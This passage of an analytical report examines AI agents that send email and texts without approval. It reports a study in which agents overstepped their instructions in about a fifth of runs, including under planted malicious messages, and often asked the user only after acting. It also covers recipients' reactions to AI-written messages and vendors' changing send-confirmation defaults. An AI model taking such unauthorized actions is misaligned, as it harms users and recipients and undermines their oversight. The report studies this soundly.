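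The overall rate is probably too high for ordinary email, because every task contains some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction, a tempting shortcut or a planted malicious message. A request to confirm a dentist's appointment usually contains none. At 19.2 percent, almost eight of the 40 daily messages in the worked example would go beyond the user's instructions, and she would probably stop using the agent. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their 44 original cases may reflect which failures people document and share. Any such bias would carry over to the 286 tasks created from those cases.

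Some features of the study could instead make the rate too low. The judge checked only for unauthorized actions listed in advance, so any others would not be counted. Runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, which makes them a poor test of failures that develop over long sessions, such as the one Yue described.

It can also be hard to tell whether a message exceeds an instruction. In one task, a performer asks the AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. Sending the full file, which includes guest lists and unreleased recordings, is clearly unauthorized. In one run, the AI agent sent the dates along with the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. The human reviewer thought this went too far, but the judging model classified it as acceptable context. Two careful users might also disagree about whether to approve the email.

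Comparisons between matched tasks are more informative than the overall rate. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 percent when someone had planted malicious instructions. This is a problem for automated checks that look mainly for attacks and leaks, because agents may overstep more often without an attacker involved.

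The agents were not reliably more careful when the stakes were higher. In 91 other pairs, they overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when the action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or financial loss, and in 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference that chance could explain. More than a third of all the oversteps occurred in tasks where the unauthorized action would cause no direct harm, as with Stanton's innocuous email. A vendor that counted only harmful outcomes would miss these oversteps, even though they can lead a user to disconnect her account.

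The researchers also ran 30 tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. An agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 percent of these sets of three. If oversteps happened independently at the overall rate, the figure would be about 47 percent. Agents therefore tended to behave the same way each time they repeated a task. This gives users some reason to trust an agent with a type of message it has handled well, but less reason to trust it with other types.

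Agents that contacted the simulated user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and area of the task. It doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, since agents may have asked more often when the limits of a task were easy to recognize. The simulated user was also unrealistically reliable. It was instructed to refuse every unauthorized proposal, whereas Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

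Agents that decided for themselves when to ask the user often asked too late. In 313 runs, an agent took an unauthorized action and also contacted the user. In 214 of those runs, it contacted the user only after the first unauthorized action. If that action is sending a message, the recipient could already have it by the time the agent asks.

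## How recipients judge messages written or sent by AI

Katie Jacobs Stanton lost trust in her agent over an email she considered harmless. The recipient of such an email may also think less of the sender, even if nothing in it is wrong. Experiments suggest that this happens mainly when the message is personal and the recipient learns that AI wrote it. They provide much less evidence about messages sent without approval, because recipients in the main experiments were never told that nobody had read the message first.

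Suppose the landlord gets a correct reply accepting Thursday and later learns how the tenant produced it. The tenant may have written it herself and used AI to improve the wording. AI may have written all of it, and she read it before sending it. Or her agent may have written and sent it, and she still hasn't read it. In the first two cases, she at least knows what she agreed to. In the third, the landlord has reason to doubt both her effort and whether she knows that a plumber is coming.

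### When recipients know about the AI

For *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman asked 1,100 professionals to judge managers' emails written with low, medium or high levels of AI help. According to TUN's *Is Using AI for Workplace Communication Damaging Your Credibility?*, 83 percent considered a supervisor sincere when the AI had helped a little, but only 40 to 52 percent did when it had helped a lot. Ratings of professionalism fell less, from 95 percent to between 69 and 73 percent. The researchers highlighted the AI-written parts of the email, according to USC Marshall, the business school where Cardon teaches. Real emails don't have this highlighting, so the study shows how people react once they notice AI help, but not how often they would notice it.

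Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found a larger effect among 647 Americans. Each participant imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: thanks from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT had generated all four. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written every word, and others that Alex had used a chatbot for the entire message and changed nothing. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence. Those told that Alex had used a chatbot rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than those told that Alex had written the email. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating from participants who thought Alex wrote the email was higher than about 95 percent of the ratings from those who thought a chatbot did.

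Recipients seem to object mostly to the missing effort. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, 654 people also rated how much mental effort the sender had made and how well the message reflected the sender's feelings. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that lower ratings on these questions completely explained the penalty statistically, though people who already disliked the sender might also have assumed less effort. Interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) also suggest that effort matters. Most participants saw another person's use of AI for advice on communicating as a sign of effort, and one almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. An agent that answered the daughter while her mother was busy would show no such effort.

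The penalty for using AI nearly disappeared in two experiments with real money. Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, had 1,637 people play a game in which one player wrote a message asking a stranger to send points worth 10 cents each. The points sent were tripled, and the writer then decided how many to return. Some writers could use AI text suggestions. In the first experiment, telling readers about the AI made no significant difference to the points they sent or the trust they reported. In the second, AI-assisted messages earned slightly fewer points whether or not readers knew about the AI, but AI use explained only about 1 percent of the variation in points sent.

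These results may differ because the game involved strangers with no relationship to protect. The AI also did less, since writers could ignore its suggestions. However, a smaller role for AI doesn't always protect the sender. In an experiment with 547 participants, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" for both AI-assisted and wholly AI-created messages.

### When recipients don't know

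Most emails have no label showing who wrote them. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, another group read the emails without being told anything about AI, and rated Alex as highly as the group that believed Alex had written every word. Yet 45.7 percent of all participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. In the second experiment, people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely than other participants to suspect that someone else had done so.

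The researchers told a final group that they couldn't be certain whether Alex or a chatbot had written the email. To estimate how suspicious these readers were, Zhu and Molnar treated their impression as a weighted average:

uncertain impression = (1 − p) × impression of a human writer + p × impression of an AI user

On the study's standardized scale, readers' average impression was 0.39 for a human writer, −0.94 for an AI user and 0.13 when authorship was uncertain. If the uncertain score is treated as a weighted average of the other two, readers implicitly gave AI authorship a probability of about 19 percent. Even with a reminder about chatbots, they judged Alex as if a human had probably written the email.

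*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) also found no difference in perceived trustworthiness between the two kinds of post when they were unlabeled, and participants were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Readers were warier of unlabeled online comments in *Label Over Logic?* (2026). Their average trust in the commenter was 3.69 when a label credited a human, 2.93 when it credited AI and 2.83 when there was no label. People may be quicker to doubt a stranger who is arguing online than a friend who sends thanks.

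An older experiment separated suspicion of AI use from actual use. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a messaging app, and randomly gave some of them Google's suggested replies. The more participants thought their partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative they rated the partner and the less close they felt. But a partner's actual use improved both ratings, probably because it made the conversation more positive. Participants were poor at detecting use, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. The link between suspicion and lower ratings is only a correlation, and some participants may have suspected AI because they already found their partner cold.

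An AI-written message may not harm the relationship, and could even help it, if the recipient never finds out. But recipients can probably discover AI use more easily when the agent sends a message unsupervised than when the user has read the draft. The landlord might meet the tenant on the stairs, mention Thursday's visit, and find that the tenant knows nothing about it. The message might also reveal that an agent sent it, as the apology to Sridhar Vembu did. Small risks add up over many messages to the same person. If each reply had a 2 percent chance of revealing that the tenant hadn't read it, the chance that at least one of 50 replies would do so is about 64 percent.

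### Whether anyone read the message

None of these studies isolates the effect of learning that the sender never saw the message. Zhu and Molnar came closest to testing a message sent without supervision, because they told participants that Alex had not changed the chatbot's text. But Alex had still chosen to write to the participant and could have read every word before sending the email. In the experiments by Hohenstein and Purcell, senders chose which suggestions to use.

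Surveys and interviews suggest that some recipients care whether a person has paid attention to AI-supported work before sharing it. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, some of whom described what they expect from colleagues who share such work. Of these, 149 said they looked for signs of human attention and lost trust in the sender when they found none.

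Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people in Pakistani education. The only student among them accepted AI wording in feedback if it carried the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that the teacher had pasted in without reading. The student would look for help elsewhere after discovering undisclosed AI use. A teacher who also coordinates other staff expected that parents who discovered AI-written messages would think the school didn't care about their child. Farooq and colleagues conclude that participants treated disclosure of AI use as a sign of whether the teacher had reviewed the work. One student's answers can't show how recipients in general would react, and the researchers call for experiments on whether disclosing that a teacher reviewed the work changes trust.

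Patients surveyed for *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* trusted clinical trial documents least when AI produced them without human involvement, and most when humans wrote them without AI. This supports the idea that review matters, but people may want an expert to check medical information for accuracy and still not care whether a friend has checked a text message.

The comment experiment gives a less encouraging hint. *Label Over Logic?* used two mixed labels in addition to those for human and AI authors. Comments labeled "Human+AI" received an average trust rating of 3.39 and those labeled "AI+Human" received 3.06, compared with 2.93 for those labeled as AI alone. If readers took "AI+Human" to mean that a person had revised the AI's text, that revision added only 0.13 points, and the margins of error overlap. However, the result may not apply to messages that commit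 someone to a plan, such as being home on Thursday, because online comments don't do that.

Researchers could directly test how much send confirmation protects the relationship when the content is fine. They would show all participants the same AI-written reply, tell half that the sender had read and approved it and the other half that an agent had sent it without the sender reading it, and compare the ratings. The difference could be small, because recipients already penalize AI-written messages that the sender could have read. A user who approves every draft might therefore avoid mistakes and still seem insincere.

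### Apologies, condolences, favors and routine replies

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of message on 280 people. Participants imagined receiving a text from a friend, John, after a neighborhood event. Some saw a note that John had written parts of it "with the help of AI". Participants then rated John's warmth (traits such as kindness and trustworthiness) from 1 to 7.

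| John's message | Warmth without the AI note | Warmth with the AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The note clearly made John seem less warm when he gave thanks or apologized, but the small increases in warmth when he boasted or blamed could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI help makes a message weaker evidence about the sender's character, whether that evidence is good or bad. In a separate study, they asked 119 people how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send John's message. They used the answers to calculate a score from 0, which points entirely to a cold person, to 1, which points entirely to a warm one. An apology scored 0.75 without the AI note and 0.50 with it, which means the labeled apology was not evidence of either warmth or coldness.

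AI use probably harms condolences in the same way. Khadpe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu and others in which people who appeared to use AI for condolences or invitations seemed less warm. In an experiment on emotional support in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but the advantage disappeared when they believed AI had written the reply. In another experiment, reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, AI wrote every reply, but participants rated those labeled as human more empathetic. The more they suspected that a person had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it.

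None of these experiments tested an ordinary request for a favor. Purcell's game came closest. In it, writers asked strangers to risk money on them, and AI help made little difference. A friend might react differently to an AI-written request for help moving house, because the sender is asking for a day of work after spending less than five minutes on the message.

If Khadpe's explanation is right, recipients should mind AI least in routine replies, because agreeing to a time reveals little about anyone's character. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. In its survey, 1,455 members of a patient advisory group read replies to a refill request, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower on a five-point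 scale when they were told that AI, rather than a human, had written the reply.

Those patients also rated AI-written text 0.30 points higher than human-written text, whatever the label said. If this preference and the penalty for an AI label simply add up, an honestly labeled AI reply would score 0.17 points higher than an honestly labeled human one. The penalty was no smaller for the refill than for the possible cancer, which counts against the idea that people mind AI less when little is at stake. The survey measured satisfaction with an exchange, so it may have missed patients who were satisfied with the answer but thought less of the doctor.

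Approving an AI draft may therefore not be enough for apologies and condolences. A user who wants the message to show that she cares should probably write it herself. In a message about the plumber's visit, the landlord mostly needs a correct date.

### Whether norms will adapt

Supporters of unsupervised sending can reply that recipients will stop minding once such messages are common. Few people feel slighted by an automatic reminder from their dentist. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may get used to AI-written replies and then care less about who wrote them.

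So far there is only slight evidence that experience with AI makes recipients more accepting of AI-written messages. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalized disclosed AI messages slightly less than people who rarely or never used it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about reviewing proposed code changes, 64.9 percent of reviewers initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. The gap was a little smaller among those who had reviewed more AI work, but the correlation was only −0.13. People who like AI probably use it more and object to it less, which could also explain both results.

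Recipients may penalize AI use even when they expect it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure lowered trust whether or not people already suspected AI use. Zhu and Molnar found the same penalty in a second experiment seven months after their first, but seven months is a short time for a norm to change, and the second experiment used different messages.

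Researchers could get better evidence by showing the same labeled messages to new participants every year, including some described as sent without the sender reading them. They would also need to track ratings of unlabeled messages, because the gap in ratings might close either because recipients think better of people who use AI or because they suspect everyone of using it. Under Zhu and Molnar's formula, if readers thought an unlabeled email had an 80 percent chance of coming from AI, their average impression of its sender would fall from 0.43 to about −0.67. The penalty for admitting AI use would then be much smaller, but people who write their own thank-you notes would get less credit for them.

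A vendor could also test this with real correspondence by randomly choosing which consenting users' agents send without approval, then comparing how often each group's contacts reply over the following year. It would need to analyze routine and personal mail separately. A landlord may soon get used to agents that write to arrange a plumber, but if people value an apology for the effort behind it, they may still value one from an agent less, even once they are used to AI.

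## How send settings changed in particular products

The recipient of an agent's message seldom knows which setting allowed the agent to send it, and the sender may not know either, because vendors have changed these settings several times since 2025. The table shows the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. The default in each row is what a user gets without changing anything.

| Date | Product | What it can send | Default | Can the user skip approval? |
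|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Email | Asks before sending | No known way |
| December 2025 | Claude's Gmail integration | Nothing | Cannot write email | Not applicable |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's workspace agents | Whatever their connected apps allow | Asks before sending | Yes, if the agent's builder changes the setting |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT with a connected email account | Email | Normally asks before sending | Yes, for some apps and accounts |
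| August 18, 2026 | Claude's Gmail connector | Email | Asks before sending | Yes |
| August 20, 2026 | ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin | iMessage, SMS and RCS texts | Asks before sending | Yes, one conversation at a time |
| September 29, 2026 | OpenAI's dots | Messages through connected apps | Asks before sensitive actions | Partly, by defining what a dot does on its own |
| Late October 2026 | Claude's Gmail connector, in new sessions of most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Email | Sends unless an automated check flags the email or the organization requires approval | Approval is already off, but the user can restore it |

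Only the last row records a change that removed send confirmation for people who had it by default. Most of the other rows record a new way to send messages, with approval turned on at first.

### How Claude went from reading email to sending it

At the end of 2025, Claude could not send email. A December 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* describes a beta feature for paying customers that searched their mail and answered questions about it, with links to the original messages, but could not create or change emails. The tenant could have asked Claude what her landlord had written about the plumber, but she would have had to put any reply into Gmail and send it herself.

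On August 18, 2026, Anthropic let Claude send, reply to and forward emails in Gmail. By default, Claude asked for approval before each action, but users could choose to let it act without asking. Press coverage emphasized that option. In *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, Schoon called the change a huge step, although he also reported that asking was the default. About ten weeks later, sending without approval became the default for many subscribers.

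At that stage, the Gmail connector divided its tools into read-only tools and tools that could write or delete, according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*. The reading tools started at "Always allow". The writing tools, which covered replies as well as labels and spam reports, started at "Needs approval". Users could switch between "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Block". Blocking the sending tools while leaving drafting on would probably have limited Claude to drafting, the safest arrangement for someone who wanted help only with wording.

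"Always allow" is a broad permission here because it applies to a tool rather than to a correspondent. Engadget advises starting with approval and relaxing it once the user is comfortable with the quality and tone of the replies. A user can judge tone from a handful of emails, but would learn little about rare factual errors even from a two-week trial with no mistakes.

### Auto mode becomes the default

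On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, would start in Auto mode by default from August 14 on Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen a different default might see a one-time question about switching, and those who had pinned a default would keep it. On October 22, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans.

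Anthropic did not make Auto mode the default for everyone. It promised to email the administrators of Enterprise customers before changing the default for their organizations. Its October announcement also left out free accounts, although by then anyone with a Claude account could use the Gmail connector. Free users would therefore presumably still see an approval request before each email, while subscribers who had not changed their settings would not.

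Anthropic first made this check the default for software work. In Claude Code, it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Nearly every email to another person is irreversible and leaves that environment, so blocking all such actions would stop Claude from sending almost any email. Since Anthropic says Claude can send email in Auto mode, the check must use some narrower test to separate ordinary messages from risky ones.

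That narrower test might resemble the rules for code. Claude Code's check should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. It also distinguishes between public, private and trusted destinations for code uploads. A similar check on email recipients would stop the tenant's bank statement from going to a stranger.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is sensible when an agent keeps trying dangerous things. But an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date in a message, would probably not be blocked, so even a long run of such mistakes would not bring back the approval prompts.

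Anthropic notes that the safety data it published with the change, including the study of paid testers, is specifically about Claude Code. It has also applied the default to email, though the published justification for it comes from coding.

Auto mode may still be an improvement for some users. Someone who had set sending to "Always allow" in September had already given up her own review, so she gains some protection if the automated check now examines her emails. But her earlier setting may prevent that. In Claude Code, Auto mode sets aside permissions broad enough to let an agent run any code, but narrower permissions still take effect before an action reaches the check. If the Gmail connector works the same way, a standing permission to send could let emails bypass the check.

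### Two copies of one support page

The new default required only a small change in wording on Anthropic's help page for its Google connectors. In a copy from October 29, Anthropic states that "by default" Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In a copy from November 27, Anthropic states that Claude asks "by default, outside Auto mode".

The three added words reverse the sentence's meaning for a subscriber who has never opened her settings. In October, she could read the sentence and correctly expect Claude to ask her. By late November, the sentence still contained the phrase "by default", but her default was Auto mode, so the exception applied to her. A reader who doesn't know which mode she is in can't tell from the sentence whether Claude will ask.

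Anthropic made the same addition to its descriptions of sharing, moving and trashing files in Google Drive. It also added an explanation of Auto mode and a warning that the check can miss risky actions. The warning appears in the general instructions and in the answer on whether Claude can send emails, but not in the note about Google's consent screen, which a new user may consult when she sees that Claude is requesting permission to send mail. That note includes the words "outside Auto mode" but no explanation of what happens in that mode.

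In the October copy of the page, Claude could see information about an attachment but not its contents. By the November copy, it could open attachments of up to about 12 megabytes. This makes Claude more useful, since it can answer a question about an attached lease. But Claude gained this access in the same period in which Anthropic stopped requiring approval by default. That makes the approval change more consequential, because Claude has more private material that it could mistakenly repeat to somebody else.

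The two copies show that Anthropic edited the page sometime in those four weeks. The rollout was due in the week after October 22, so some subscribers may already have been in Auto mode on October 29, when the page still described approval as the default and listed no exceptions.

### How a Claude user restores approval

Users can restore approval by switching to Manual, which also restores it for Claude's other actions. Where the option is available, they can instead set the Gmail tool to "Always ask" and leave the rest of the session in Auto mode. According to Engadget, users reach the tool settings by clicking the plus sign in the chat, opening Connectors and selecting Gmail.

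"Always ask" is better for someone who worries mainly about messages to other people. It lets her save her attention for actions that reach a recipient, rather than calendar searches and label changes she could easily undo. But in Auto mode, Claude might not ask before using a tool still marked "Needs approval". "Needs approval" was the starting value under the old default, and in its November instructions Anthropic tells users to select "Always ask".

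Members of Team and Enterprise plans have less control, because the plan's owner decides whether they can let these actions run without asking. If an employer requires approval, that setting overrides Auto mode for everyone. This protects the people the company writes to from careless employees' mistakes, but it also means more prompts for employees who answer only routine mail.

Claude can also reach the same mailbox through the browser extension. If it works in Gmail's website instead of through the connector, the extension's own mode determines whether it asks for approval, and changing the connector's settings would presumably have no effect. The tenant could therefore restore approval for one and still find that Claude had sent a reply through the other.

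Manual mode in the extension may also give the tenant less control than its name suggests. Anthropic introduces it as a mode in which Claude pauses before each action. But according to the detailed instructions, Claude first shows a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude acts independently within it and checks again before other sensitive actions, such as downloading a file. If the plan is to answer the landlord in Gmail, approving it could conceivably cover the reply too, in which case the tenant would have approved a message to the right person without reading it.

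Claude may not make a purchase, create an account or permanently delete an email in any of the extension's modes, but it may send an email. Although users cannot undo either sending or permanent deletion, Anthropic has a practical reason to treat them differently, because many people want an agent to answer mail and few need one to delete it permanently.

### OpenAI's permission levels

When OpenAI announced Operator, its first agent for consumers, it said the agent, which worked in a web browser, "should ask for approval" before significant actions such as placing an order or sending an email, as quoted by Futurism. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, also asked permission before sending email, according to Fox News' *OpenAI chief urges US to maintain 'lead' in AI developments*.

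By June 2026, ChatGPT could send email from a chat through a connected account, but a TechRadar reviewer who tried it had to click "Allow" before the message was sent. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, and wrote in its release notes that users could "approve important actions" as it worked. That phrase is vaguer than the earlier promises, but it is weak evidence of a looser policy because OpenAI's help pages still list email first among examples of actions that may need additional review.

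For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI describes four permission levels:

- "Always ask" requires approval even to read information.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets minor changes through. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- "Allow all actions" removes approval prompts for every supported action.

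The third level applies when no other setting overrides it, so whether ChatGPT asks before sending an email by default depends on whether sending counts as low-risk. OpenAI does not classify every email the same way, but it says that an action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. A reply to the landlord is at least hard to undo. Sending is therefore probably not low-risk in most cases, and a user who hasn't changed the settings should normally see an approval card, though OpenAI's wording allows exceptions.

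One button on the card is easy to misread. Besides approving the action once, the user may be able to choose "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the current action and later low-risk ones on the same account. A tenant who clicks it while approving a reply might think she has given standing permission for replies. If OpenAI treats her next email as higher-risk, she will still see a card for it. This is a little annoying, but her misunderstanding doesn't cause an email to be sent without review.

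Permissions can also differ between accounts in the same app. Someone with two mailboxes could require approval for the one she uses at work and relax that requirement for the one she uses for shopping. This division is crude, but it takes no effort once set up and separates correspondents better than a single rule for all email.

### Text messages through a Mac

Two days after Anthropic let Claude send Gmail messages, OpenAI released a plugin for Apple's Messages app. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) explains that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use it to search, prepare and send texts. The plugin does not work in ordinary ChatGPT chats. Sataua's *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026) reports that users must install the plugin and grant several system permissions, including access to the entire disk, before ChatGPT can text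 on their behalf.

By default, the user must confirm each text before it is sent. The user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". OpenAI warns that the second option removes the final review. To undo it, the user opens the Computer use settings, selects Manage next to Messages and removes the chat from the always-allowed list.

This standing permission is much narrower than "Always allow" for a Gmail tool and resembles the per-recipient permission suggested in the study of standing rules. The tenant could let ChatGPT text her partner about dinner and still approve every text to her landlord herself.

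Limiting who an agent can message without approval does not limit what it can write. A usually low-stakes conversation can turn to money or illness, and the permission still applies. In a group chat, the permission presumably covers everyone in the group.

As released, the plugin also differs from Claude because of a known bug. If the user gives a task full access, or otherwise turns off approval prompts, Messages may be unable to display the confirmation it needs before sending. A general decision to turn off prompts may therefore stop texts from going out, whereas the same kind of decision in Claude lets email go out. OpenAI suggests switching to a mode that can show or handle approvals, and may later fix the bug in a way that removes the difference.

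None of these settings gives recipients a choice. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family* points out that people don't always know whether someone they are talking to has let a chatbot into the conversation. The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that his contacts would never be notified if he installed the plugin. Both warnings were mainly about ChatGPT reading private messages, but the same problem applies to sending. The landlord can't ask for texts that a person has read, because he has no way to know which kind he is getting.

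### OpenAI's automated check and shared agents

OpenAI's automated check, which users see as "Approve for me" or Auto-review, is much like Anthropic's Auto mode. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable it in the settings before they can select it from the permissions menu. Enabling it doesn't change existing chats.

The check can remove almost every interruption. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own coding use, 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the agent's protected workspace and would have required a person's approval. The check approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three. If a check on email had the same ratios, the user in the worked example would get one question about every six days instead of 40 a day. OpenAI cautions that the ratios depend on the use and the setup, and email could easily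 produce more questions than coding does.

Companies can also share agents among employees. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of April 29, 2026, describes agents that work on a schedule or answer requests in Slack. Actions that write to other systems need human approval by default, but the person who builds the agent can change this. One employee may therefore turn off approval, and another may later ask the agent to contact a client, assuming it will show her the message first.

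OpenAI also lets administrators restrict the values that an action accepts. A company could presumably use this to limit recipients to its own domain, so that an agent could write to colleagues but not to customers. OpenAI advises administrators to agree on procedures for review, approval and rollback before a broad launch. Rollback can restore an altered record, but it can't remove an email from a client's inbox.

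### What a dot may send on its own

OpenAI unveiled dots, its always-on agents, at its developer conference on September 29, 2026, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI also lets users define what their dots may do without asking for approval.

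The messages a dot sends without approval therefore depend partly on the user's rules and partly on what counts as sensitive. Examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on December 2, 2026, suggest where the line might fall. In one, a dot notices that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper and starts a refund request "once you approve". In another, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. OpenAI mentions no approval in this case, though rearranging shifts usually means writing to volunteers. The promotional example has too little detail to show whether OpenAI considers such messages routine or just left out the approval step.

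A reply about the tenant's lease would probably count as sensitive, while a reply about the plumber looks more like the volunteer shifts. If she wants to see both, it's safest to write a rule that covers all outgoing messages and test it first with an email to herself.

OpenAI treats purchases more strictly. When it launched ChatGPT Wallet in November, it required users to review the items and the total, select a card and approve the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. A fingerprint scan proves that the account owner was present, which a click on "Allow" does not. A careless email can do far more damage than an unwanted purchase, and the purchase is usually easier to reverse. The stricter rule may apply to purchases because their price is known in advance, while the damage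 from a message is not. Steele reported that OpenAI aims to give dots more control over purchases in time.

With the December announcement, OpenAI also made dots available on its Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. The Enterprise default gives employees the agent, but it doesn't mean that the agent's messages go out without approval. It does offer the choice of rules to many people who never asked for an always-on agent.

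### Email assistants and sales agents

Not all products built mainly for email have moved in the same direction as Claude. Superhuman and Town still do not send replies to outsiders automatically, and Mail Agent lets the user choose.

Mistral's Work agent reduces the risk of standing permission by limiting it to one session. When the agent asks to send an email, the user can approve that one email or choose "Always allow", which covers the same function for the rest of the session. A tenant answering twenty party invitations can skip the prompts that evening and will see them again when she writes to her landlord in a later session. By contrast, ChatGPT's permission to text a particular chat lasts until the user removes it. People seldom review permissions they have granted, so automatic expiry protects them from choices they have forgotten.

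Companies often advertise sales outreach agents as fully autonomous, but that autonomy may cover only finding prospects and writing messages, not sending them. According to Expertise AI's *Approvals*, updated in June 2026, a business agent pauses before it sends an email, updates a record or posts a message. A person can edit the action first, and the product keeps a history of what that person approved or rejected. Nylas supplies accounts for agents that send by themselves. Its *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes rules added in April that let developers restrict an agent to approved recipients or block a competitor's domain. Nylas rejects a forbidden email before it leaves. A list of approved recipients would have stopped most of the AI Village agents' emails to charities, but it suits sales badly because sales agents write to people who are not yet on any list. The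 company must either approve new recipients in advance or let the agent email strangers without anyone checking the messages first.

### Who now has to change a setting

Anthropic is the only vendor in the table that changed a default from approving each email to sending without approval. The change applied to subscribers first and was due to reach Enterprise customers after notice to their administrators. OpenAI mostly added options. ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sending email in July 2025, and ChatGPT still normally asks in late 2026, but users can now waive approval for some apps, for single text conversations and, within limits, for a dot. The approval rules for purchases have not changed. At Superhuman and Town, drafts still go through a person before they reach outside recipients.

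If Claude's subscribers had the same preferences as the students in the Virginia Tech screening survey, about a third would want mostly manual control and would now need to find a setting to get it. Before late October, people who wanted fewer prompts had to find the setting, but each prompt reminded them to look for it, while subscribers who now want more control get no such reminder.

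## Whether competition removes confirmation defaults

Competition probably encourages vendors to offer ways to skip send confirmation, but there is little evidence that it drove the one clear change of default. Anthropic made that change and cited its users' habits, its safety tests and the extra work people got done. Vendors rarely say they are copying a rival, so stated reasons can't show whether competition played a part.

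Three explanations for why vendors remove confirmation defaults are worth testing. Vendors may copy rivals to avoid losing users. They may make a setting the default because many users already choose it. Or they may learn from tests that an automated check protects users better than prompts do. More than one explanation can be true of the same decision, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When the default changes | Which actions keep approval | What brings approval back |
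|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rivals | Soon after a rival's change | Those where users would leave a vendor that stopped asking | Losing users, or a rival restoring it |
| Ratifying habits | After many users have turned prompts off | Those where users still read and refuse | Users turning prompts back on |
| Learning from tests | After tests favor the check, whatever rivals do | Those where the check does worse than people, or has no test results | New tests or incidents that reveal what the check misses |

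### A model with two vendors

Suppose two vendors sell email agents that differ only in whether the user must approve each message. A user who moves to the agent that doesn't ask saves k, the value of the time spent checking a draft. She gives up the protection of her own review. She prefers the agent that doesn't ask if

k > p̂ × c × D

As before, c is the share of bad drafts she catches and D is the average damage from a bad message. The new term, p̂, is her estimate of the error rate. The true rate, p, doesn't affect her choice until she learns about it.

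In the worked example, checking a draft costs 25 cents and an attentive user catches 80 percent of the bad ones. Suppose a bad message costs her $300 on average, and she thinks one draft in 5,000 is bad when one in 500 is. She expects giving up approval to lose her about 5 cents a message, so she thinks she comes out 20 cents ahead on each. The true expected loss is 48 cents, which leaves her 23 cents worse off per message, or $9.20 a day.

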